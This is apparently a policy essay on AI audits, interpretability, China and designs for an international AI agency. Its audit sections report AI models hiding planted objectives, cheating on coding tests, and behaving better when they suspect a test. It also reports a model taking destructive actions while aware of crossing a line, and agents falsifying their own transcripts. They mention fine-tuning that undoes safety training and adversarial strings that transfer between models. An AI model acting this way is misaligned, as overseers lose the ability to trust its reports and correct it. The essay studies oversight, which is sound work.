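These researchers had full access to their own small model, but no method for finding a hidden loyalty and no estimate of how often they would miss one. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues called scaling up thorough analysis an open challenge and noted that AI audits of any kind lacked widely adopted norms. When Schumer asked for explainability, an audit of a frontier model's internals therefore rated only "named" on the four-level scale.

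The field had already paid attention to interpretability. According to Dario Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the conventional wisdom for decades was that nobody could understand such models, and Chris Olah was one of the first to attempt a systematic programme. Amodei heads Anthropic, where Olah works. According to the advocates' page, its writers had urged a major foundation about a decade earlier to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way, but the foundation did not.

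### Access for outside auditors

Auditors could ask for more access before interpretability matured. Casper and colleagues reviewed audits of the leading proprietary models and found that outside auditors had mostly been given "black-box" access, meaning they could send the model questions and read its answers. With "white-box" access, an auditor can also see the weights and activations and train the model further. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

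A strong argument for white-box access is that it lets auditors fine-tune the model, which doesn't require understanding how the model works. Researchers had shown that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety training. An auditor who can't fine-tune may therefore never see abilities that someone who stole the model could bring out in an afternoon. ARC was unable to fine-tune GPT-4 when it evaluated the model.

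Access to a model's weights also lets an auditor search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail. The auditor can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use this to find strings of apparent nonsense that no human tester would think of typing. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from finding such strings on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

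Their argument from interpretability is more speculative. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Questioning the model can produce examples of this but can't easily rule it out. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics. The logic is sound, but a capable model will usually infer a user's politics whether or not it panders to them. The classifier would then succeed, and the auditor would learn only that the model could pander.

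*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Such access works for any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger access, and lets auditors test the system as it would behave in practice. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who also consider black-box access useful but not sufficient.

Companies had an obvious reason to resist, because stolen weights would give away both a trade secret and a potentially dangerous model. Google had lobbied the EU in 2021 with the argument that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues suggested three safeguards:

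- An interface could let auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the weights. This is difficult to design, because some harmless-looking outputs would allow a clever auditor to reconstruct parts of the model.
- Auditors could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in a similar way.
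- Contracts and laws could punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

The second and third safeguards needed no new science in 2023. At the Senate's forum on explainability that November, Trask's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) described a broad consensus that outside parties had to verify the safety of AI systems. Someone could have drafted an access rule for senators to consider. Access was the easiest of the five needs for the field to have prepared for.

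### Looking for planted behaviour

Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025 was the first prominent attempt to meet the third need, showing that a method works when the answer is already known. Researchers taught a language model about flaws in the automated scoring system used to train such models, then trained it to exploit some of them. This gave the model a hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted the scoring system would rate highly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

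*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The successful teams had the weights and the training data, and used sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth team could only question the model. This supports the case for access, but not specifically for interpretability, since searching the training data may have been just as useful. It is also weak evidence of how often audits miss hidden objectives. Even if the four teams counted as independent trials, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams were looking for the same objective in the same model.

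Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test they could repeat. They made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One model quietly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained every model not to confess, at one of two strengths.

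An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and another model judged whether any was right. The table compares some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Looks inside the model? | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
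| A helper model gets the target to write users' messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of the target's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards "honesty" | Yes | 22.3% |

The most effective tools did not examine the model's internals. On the easiest group of models, the five interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent perform slightly worse. The honesty tool did badly partly because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

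Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs when it could just talk to the model, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which features were active. But two of the black-box tools found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming in that model, but the agent still failed to guess what was wrong.

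These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit lowers the risk. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of these behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, the chance falls only to 8%. An official would hardly want to approve a powerful model on that basis. Assuming no false alarms is also generous, because the agent had ten guesses and every model in the set had a hidden behaviour.

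A stronger investigator might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make better use of good tools as they improve. However, they warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally during training, and their main results come from one base model. AuditBench comes closer than the earlier game to meeting the second, third and fifth needs, but it does not measure coverage.

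### From full understanding to narrower tools

Interpretability has fallen furthest short of early hopes in coverage, the share of a model's concepts that researchers can identify. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found about 3% of them at most. Amodei set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The AuditBench results from February 2026 fell well short of that goal.

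Google DeepMind's team had reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders a month before the essay. The team compared features from a sparse autoencoder with a linear probe for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise a property directly from a model's activations. The probe did better on kinds of request that were not in its training data, so the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

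This finding was useful for a monitor that looks for one known problem. A company can collect thousands of harmful requests, train a probe on them and measure how many new ones it misses, which satisfies the second, third and fifth needs for that one property. But nobody has a collection of real examples of hidden loyalties to train on. A sparse autoencoder lets an investigator explore a model without knowing what to look for, so the DeepMind result doesn't rule out that use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool.

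In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) that it no longer aimed to work out everything a model does. Instead, it would choose practical safety problems and measure its progress on them. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models but now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more.

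Giving up on full understanding makes sense if the aim is to catch more problems soon. But it leaves the fourth need unmet for an auditor who has to certify that something is absent, and no major laboratory now promises to meet that need.

Researchers have since had modest success with Schumer's original request, though. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce demonstrated a tool that explains a common mistake. A small open model had said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The tool showed activity in the model connected with the September 11 attacks, other dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model got the answer right. A senator could follow this explanation, and the correction is evidence that it was true. But it explains one answer from one small model, and most answers have no such simple cause.

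### Internals in system cards

Developers now use interpretability before they release a model, and they report some of the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. They most often use it to address a weakness of behavioural tests, which is that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested.

Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's 2025 work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced his team's change of direction. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns connected with the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and weakened them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which meant that the ordinary tests had made it look better than it was. This experiment was more informative than a general attempt to interpret the model's internals, because the researchers changed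 something inside the model and measured the effect.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added a tool that puts activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it works. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

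The descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. They also tried the tool on a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, which partly counters AuditBench's discouraging results.

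Later system cards routinely included such work. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview and found features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A companion summary, *Overview*, reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from one large audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware of crossing a line.

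A regulator could use findings like these, because a deliberate violation needs a different remedy from a misunderstanding of the rule. But nobody knows the full truth about a real model's motives, so the researchers cannot calculate how many problems they missed. A single autoencoder in the middle of a model also leaves much of it unexamined. And the researchers work for the company that wants to sell the model, so their work isn't an audit by the usual definition.

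Some of these tools have reached the "tested" level for narrow questions when a developer's own staff use them, but the procedure for outside auditors is much less developed. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) still listed "does the model have an objective it wouldn't admit to" among the questions an overseer would like to be able to ask, and proposed training a special AI system to answer them.

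The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, also in July 2026, shows that outsiders can still see little. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI finding out what its agents had done. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked into ways to falsify these records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither.

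Existing interpretability tools might not have explained the incident even with full access, since, as Henry acknowledges, they work poorly on long tasks in complicated settings. But investigators can find out whether the tools help only if the model is still available. Someone could have drafted a rule in 2023 requiring companies to preserve a model after a serious incident and let investigators run it, since the rule would not have depended on any progress in interpretability.

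## Advising on national security and China

Officials in 2023 also wanted to know what China would do if the United States regulated its AI companies, whether Beijing would keep an agreement, and which of the weapons threats they kept hearing about were real. Inspecting a model could not answer these questions. Altman had told Senator Graham that AI in warfare was far outside his expertise, and most people in the AI safety field would have had to say the same. The field had more to offer on China, at least about computer chips.

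| Question | What the answer depends on | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| Would regulation hand the lead to China? | How far behind Chinese laboratories are, what holds them back, and which rules they already face | People who read Chinese research and regulations, chip industry analysts |
| Would China keep an agreement? | What its leaders want from one, and whether outsiders could detect a breach | Former negotiators, intelligence analysts, people with contacts in Beijing |
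| Should Britain invite China to Bletchley? | What China might contribute or learn, and how allies would react | Diplomats, advised by people who know China's AI institutions |
| Which threats are real? | What attackers can already do without AI, and which steps still stop them | Biologists, weapons designers and hackers, often with a security clearance |

Secrecy makes the question about threats especially hard to answer. To judge whether a chatbot has given away a step in building a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answer, which is usually classified. Testers with a clearance can learn the answer but can't publish it, while those who can publish because they have no clearance may be testing for the wrong thing. Clearances commonly take many months, so a researcher who applied when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 might still have been waiting when Sam Altman testified to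 the Senate in May 2023.

### Money and people before 2023

In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a LessWrong reader asked why nobody had put "battle plans in the basement of the pentagon". One reply pointed to Jason Matheny, who had co-chaired the task force behind the US government's 2016 AI strategy and then founded CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Muehlhauser and Klein praised.

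CSET is the best evidence against the claim that the field had neglected national security. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $55 million over five years to launch it (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, 2019). Muehlhauser handled the grant. Matheny had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so officials already knew him. As it approached its third year, CSET announced that a larger grant had raised its total to more than $100 million over five years.

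That is about $20 million a year. At an assumed $200,000 per person, it would pay for 100 people, roughly as many as Hilton's estimate implied for all AI governance and advocacy worldwide. The comparison is loose, because most CSET analysts probably would not have described their work as preventing an existential catastrophe, and Hilton may not have counted them. Still, the spending shows that the field's main funder had not ignored Washington's security establishment.

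Several CSET people then went into government. Matheny joined the White House in 2021, and in 2022 he took over RAND, a large research institute with long ties to the Pentagon. Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, became a White House adviser on AI. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and that its staff had helped draft the reporting rules in Biden's executive order. If so, the field got text into the most important American AI document of 2023 through a defence research institute.

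Congress had also done some groundwork by setting up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission, whose members included Matheny, delivered its final report in 2021. In 2024 Schumer and his colleagues in the Senate AI Working Group adopted its spending target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. This is what Klein meant by an idea being on the shelf. Senators who wanted a licensing threshold had no such report to draw on.

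### Chips and the Chinese safety debate

On 7 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the chips used to train large models and of the equipment for making those chips. The subject had not been neglected, as CSET's analysts had spent years describing which companies and countries controlled each step of chip production. It is hard to say how much this work influenced the rule, because officials had many other sources.

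The rule was also specific enough for companies to test its limits. It covered a chip that reached two thresholds:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, had to be at least 4,800.
- It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, scored 624 × 8 = 4,992 on the first measure and exactly 600 on the second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but was legal to sell because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The Commerce Department closed this gap a year later by dropping the second threshold. By then Chinese companies had stocked up, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a newer chip that Nvidia had altered in a similar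 way. By the end of 2023 companies had worked around the export controls and the government had revised them, which puts the controls at the "tested" level of the four-level scale, well ahead of anything else governments asked for that year.

Few Westerners followed the Chinese debate about AI safety. An analyst could know how many chips a Chinese laboratory owned but not whether its engineers worried about losing control of a model, or whether anyone in the Communist Party leadership listened to them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, had been translating Chinese writing on AI in a newsletter since 2018, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment studied how Chinese officials make AI rules. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, did not publish its first broad survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, until October 2023.

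There were others besides these three, including translators at CSET and at Stanford's DigiChina project, but coverage was still thin. When Ding and Jenny Xiao reviewed 26 large Chinese models in a paper published in April 2023, they knew of no earlier in-depth analysis of such models in English, although American politicians had been talking about an AI race with China for years.

Negotiating experience was probably even scarcer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had held unofficial talks on military AI since 2019, mostly with former officials and officers, but few people in the AI safety field had ever negotiated with a government. The field had also written its lists of policy ideas for regulators. Some readers would have preferred a list for the CIA or the National Security Agency, which can act more freely when security is at stake.

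### "What about China?"

In 2023, people who proposed AI rules in Washington had to explain why the rules wouldn't help China. Altman raised the problem himself in May, warning that regulation risked slowing American industry. After a classified briefing that summer, Senator Ted Cruz told Fox News that strict Democratic rules could let China take the lead, which he called "a generational mistake". Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* described fear of stifling innovation, heightened by worry about Chinese progress, as a central theme of that September's hearings.

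China was also an argument for regulation. Schumer warned in his June speech that if the United States did not set norms for AI, the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game". At the May hearing, Senator Coons worried that Chinese models would promote a pro-China point of view (CBS News, 2023).

The objection holds only if American rules delay the leading laboratories by a large part of their lead and Chinese laboratories don't face similar delays. A licensing review that adds three months to a model's release would use up an eighth of a two-year lead but half of a six-month one. So a witness needed to know roughly how long the lead was and what Chinese regulators were doing.

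Evidence on China's regulators was easy to find. By spring 2023, as the Milken Institute summarised, China had rules on deepfakes and required companies to let users turn off recommendation algorithms. In April its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, including a requirement to get consent before using personal content. The final version took effect in August. It was milder and exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public. Chinese companies therefore faced more binding rules on chatbots than American companies. But most of the rules were about content and social order, and would have done little to stop a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

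Little of this reached the senators in a useful form. When a Senate subcommittee took up Chinese AI on 13 June, *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China's AI Totalitarianism* (Cain, 2023) concentrated on the surveillance state and the American businesses that had helped build it. The subject is serious, but legislators couldn't use it to judge whether a safety test in California would help Beijing. Eight days later, in an exchange CSIS published, someone at CSIS asked Schumer how his plan compared with regulation in China. He supposed that President Xi "and a few others" simply decided what was needed. Sheehan's study of how China makes its AI rules, published three weeks later, described a process in which academics, journalists, companies and rival ministries all shaped the text before it became law.

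A few specialists did answer the question about America's lead over China. In June 2023, Helen Toner of CSET, with Xiao and Ding, argued in Foreign Affairs that America could regulate AI without losing its position. They estimated that Chinese language models were two or three years behind, and noted that China depended on foreign chips and had strict rules of its own. In July, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Bengio and Amodei. Russell had recently visited China and thought people were slightly overstating the threat, because Chinese laboratories were mostly producing inferior copies of Western systems.

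The estimate of the American lead was reasonable at the time but soon went out of date. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. When Cruz asked Altman that May how near China was, Altman said the American lead was "not a huge amount of time", according to Fortune (2025). Chinese laboratories are now some months behind. Anyone who had argued for regulation on the basis of a two- or three-year lead would have needed a new argument within two years.

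The points about chips and about China regulating its own companies have held up better. The objection itself has never been properly tested, because Congress passed no law on frontier models. But the American lead shrank while laboratories faced almost no binding federal safety rules, so heavy regulation can't be the reason. A witness in 2023 could have made the more durable argument that the lead might shrink whatever Congress did, so legislators should choose rules that would not slow companies down much.

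### China at Bletchley

Sunak had to decide within a few months whether to invite China to his summit. Liz Truss, his predecessor, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers. China sent a vice minister of science and technology and signed the declaration about catastrophic harm.

British officials handled the risk by splitting the programme. China took part on the first day but was not among the 11 signatories of the second day's agreement on safety testing. This was ordinary diplomacy and required no theory of superintelligence. But officials also needed to know which Chinese institutions worked on AI safety and whether their researchers took the subject seriously, and the field could help with that. Days before the summit, Bengio and Russell met leading Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew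 Yao of Tsinghua University, at an English country house for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants jointly called for international coordination.

At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Similar groups have met since. These dialogues are weak evidence about what the Chinese government would accept, because the organisers invite people who are already concerned about AI risks. But they gave officials a list of people to call, which barely existed a year earlier.

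### Which threats were real

At the July 2023 hearing, Amodei warned senators that in two to three years AI systems might supply all the missing steps for a biological attack. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists for six months before the hearing. In January 2024, RAND published an experiment in which teams planned such attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts who scored the plans found no significant difference between the two groups.

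RAND's findings and Amodei's forecast are compatible, because RAND tested the models of 2023 and Amodei was forecasting later ones. His forecast also roughly matched when companies added extra biological safeguards, in 2025. The Boston laboratory trial suggests that he overestimated the danger from complete beginners, at least with the models of that year. A senator in 2023 could not have checked any of this independently. The specialists who helped Anthropic were working for the company, and it could not publish the details without teaching attackers the same steps.

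Work on nuclear risk shows how government can fill such a gap. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of America's warheads, whose cleared staff tested its models for dangerous knowledge. They later helped build a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency did not have to train its own language model or teach Anthropic's staff the secrets. A similar arrangement was technically possible in early 2023, but it needed someone who knew both organisations well enough to propose it.

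The US government has since made this kind of testing more routine. In 2026 CAISI extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS.

The subject became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself, reportedly thousands of them across the major operating systems. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering requiring companies to prove such models safe before release, but the order that followed in June was voluntary. That same month the government issued an export control directive that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model for general use. Muehlhauser's April 2023 list had included export controls on models.

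### Shenzhen and the Qiushi essay

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave matching accounts, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what kinds of incident would be reported or what the notifications would involve.

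A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His refusal is a reason to doubt that China would use a hotline in a crisis, but it is weaker evidence about whether China would keep a written agreement, which depends largely on whether outsiders could verify compliance.

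Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment about nuclear weapons in 2024. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

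Trump and Xi did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The US had just added new curbs on AI chips, and analysts in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) expected these to test the fragile détente.

Three days before the meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

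The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Its wording also shows why officials need people who read Chinese. Qing Yuan says the danger could arise during a 智能爆发, which can be translated as "intelligence explosion", the field's term for AI rapidly improving itself, or more loosely as a burst of intelligence. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and Qing Yuan does not propose slowing down. But *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract published on Qiushi's website eleven days later, repeated the sentence word for word, so the editors evidently did not regret publishing it.

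Chinese concern about control may also differ from the Western kind. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A government could want AI to obey people mainly to protect the Party's authority over them. This difference may not matter much for an agreement on models that escape their developers, since both sides would lose from an escape, but it would matter a great deal for an agreement on what models may say.

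Qing Yuan also blamed unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls, and said the resulting distrust has held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. Beijing has an obvious interest in making this argument because it wants the chips. Still, American officials face a trade-off. Export controls were the policy on which they had the best advice in 2022, but the controls may make it harder to cooperate with China on the risks about which officials had the least advice.

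The incident channel is a modest place to start. The FRONTIER Act already contains a definition of a loss-of-control incident that applies even if nobody is hurt. American and Chinese officials would still have to agree on a version in English and Chinese, and decide how much each side must reveal about a model it regards as a national asset.

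## Designing an international AI agency

An international agency with dozens of members needs a founding treaty, a budget and a plan for members who cheat, while an incident channel between two governments needs little more than an agreed definition and someone to answer the phone. When Senator Coons asked in May 2023 who should convene talks on an international body, researchers had been proposing one for more than five years. Their papers described the dilemmas involved but contained almost nothing to put in a treaty.

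### Proposals before 2023

In *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, Chidambaram (2017) argued for a single international regulator covering every use of AI. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) revised their more careful 2018 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, where governments, companies and academics would discuss policy and write standards.

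Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought AI would eventually need binding rules and a strong enforcer, because countries would have much to gain from breaking the rules and breaches would be hard to detect. But they saw no chance of governments agreeing to that soon, so they proposed an organisation that would start informally, in a neutral country, and issue only recommendations, guidelines and standards. They left governments to decide its exact purpose, its members and the issues it would regulate. By 2020 they were also willing to use an existing body such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because a new organisation might only compete with those already working on AI.

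Others doubted that one central body was a good idea. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at how countries had organised cooperation on trade, climate and other subjects. A central body has more influence, and poorer countries can more easily afford to attend its meetings than those of a dozen separate bodies. But a central body takes a long time to set up. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on a tariff cut of 26%, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on 38%. Strict rules also drive members away. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

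Cihon and colleagues deliberately took no position on how a central AI body should work. They mentioned that it might cover only the riskiest uses or only computing hardware, and warned that a badly designed one could be worse than many separate bodies.

A third group wanted countries to build AI together. Gary Marcus called for a "CERN for AI" in the New York Times in 2017, and CLAIRE, a network of European researchers, took up the comparison the following year. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European governments founded in 1954 to share the cost of machines too expensive for any one of them. The slogan therefore implied a shared, publicly funded laboratory with very large computers, but left open what its staff would build and who could use the results. Marcus at first wanted faster scientific progress and CLAIRE wanted Europe to keep up, but by 2023 Marcus was telling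 senators about a neutral laboratory for AI safety. Each aim would need a different founding text. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Those terms suit particle physics, but it would be reckless to publish a model that can break into computer networks.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the closest precedent, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under an international agency. They drew lessons about how such schemes gain and lose support and listed ways AI differs from nuclear technology, but they did not design an agency for AI.

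At the start of 2023, the idea of an international AI agency was between "named" and "specified" on the four-level scale. Researchers had thought harder about how formal the agency should be than about what its employees would do day to day.

### What a founding text has to settle

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, is the model people most often suggest for an international AI agency.

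| Choice | The IAEA's answer | What an AI agency's founders would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverts it to weapons | Whether to summarise the science, set standards, inspect developers or build models jointly |
| Members | States | Whether companies can join, and whether to start without the United States or China |
| Declarations | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Whether to declare chips, data centres, training runs or finished models |
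| Inspection | Measurements, seals, cameras and samples | Whether inspectors see only buildings and records, or also model weights |
| Breach | Missing material or undeclared activity | Whether a secret training run, a failed safety test or an escaped model counts |
| Response | The agency's board can refer a case to the UN Security Council | Whether to do the same or let members impose their own penalties |
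| Money | Mostly members' dues | Whether states or AI companies pay |

An international AI agency's purpose determines much of the rest of its design. A panel that summarises research needs no inspectors and can do useful work even if a large country does not join. An inspectorate without the United States and China would have few frontier models to inspect. But if it referred breaches to the Security Council, either country could veto any response to its own breach.

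That last problem may matter less than it seems. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan in 1946, insisted on abolishing the veto on nuclear matters. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, his critics replied that a country caught building bombs would already have wrecked the agreement, and the others could then act as they liked. The same would be true of a government caught secretly training a dangerous model, though the agency itself would still have no way to stop it.

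### Plutonium and model weights

The IAEA checks civilian nuclear programmes largely by bookkeeping. For each site and period, its inspectors calculate

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. It should have 105 kg left, so if inspectors measure 104 kg, 1 kg is missing. The agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. A gap of 1 kg could be a measurement error, but the same gap eight times in a row would be alarming because the missing plutonium would add up to 8 kg.

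This method fails for AI models because copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so the opening and closing stocks still match. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it to another country in 27 minutes. There is also no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg, since researchers still can't say at what test score a model becomes dangerous.

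Several of the IAEA's other functions carry over better.

- Declarations and site visits. Advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of manufacturers, and the data centres that train frontier models are large and use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could compare the chips in a building with the declared number and then seal the equipment. They would learn where a large training run was possible, but not what the finished model could do.
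- Standards and training. The IAEA publishes safety standards, reviews members' practices when they ask, and trains regulators from poorer countries. An AI agency could do all this without access to anyone's weights.
- The bargain. Many countries accept nuclear inspections partly because they get help with civilian technology in return. An AI agency could offer them computing power or the use of advanced models.

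The IAEA monitors material that inspectors can weigh, yet it learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. In 1997, 40 years after the IAEA's founding, its board approved a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more access to undeclared places in the countries that accept it. An AI agency would need similar powers from the start, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

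Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences, most of which make AI harder to control. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI and sell it worldwide. A country that can already retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but AI has no obvious point beyond which greater capability stops being an advantage. People had also seen what happened to Hiroshima, whereas the risk of an AI accident seemed theoretical or even fantastic in 2021. That difference has narrowed since models started breaking into real companies' systems.

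Inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also make the country that allows them more vulnerable. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would find their nuclear facilities and make them easier to bomb. An AI company would worry that inspectors might learn its trade secrets, and its government would worry that they might find weaknesses in a model the armed forces use. The arrangements that Casper and colleagues suggested for auditors, such as running tests on the company's own servers, would reduce these risks. But a foreign government has more reason and more means to steal a model than an accounting firm does.

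### Support and designs in 2023

Muehlhauser (2023) explained in a footnote to *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published on 17 April, why his list included no international agency. He thought the world needed global regulation but had not yet seen a proposal he expected to be "both feasible and effective". He guessed that the United States should act first and then persuade other influential countries to join, as it was doing with its controls on chip exports. The Netherlands and Japan restricted their exports of chipmaking equipment later that year. This supports his approach, though they had to limit only what they sold to others, while an AI agency would also have to limit what its members did at home.

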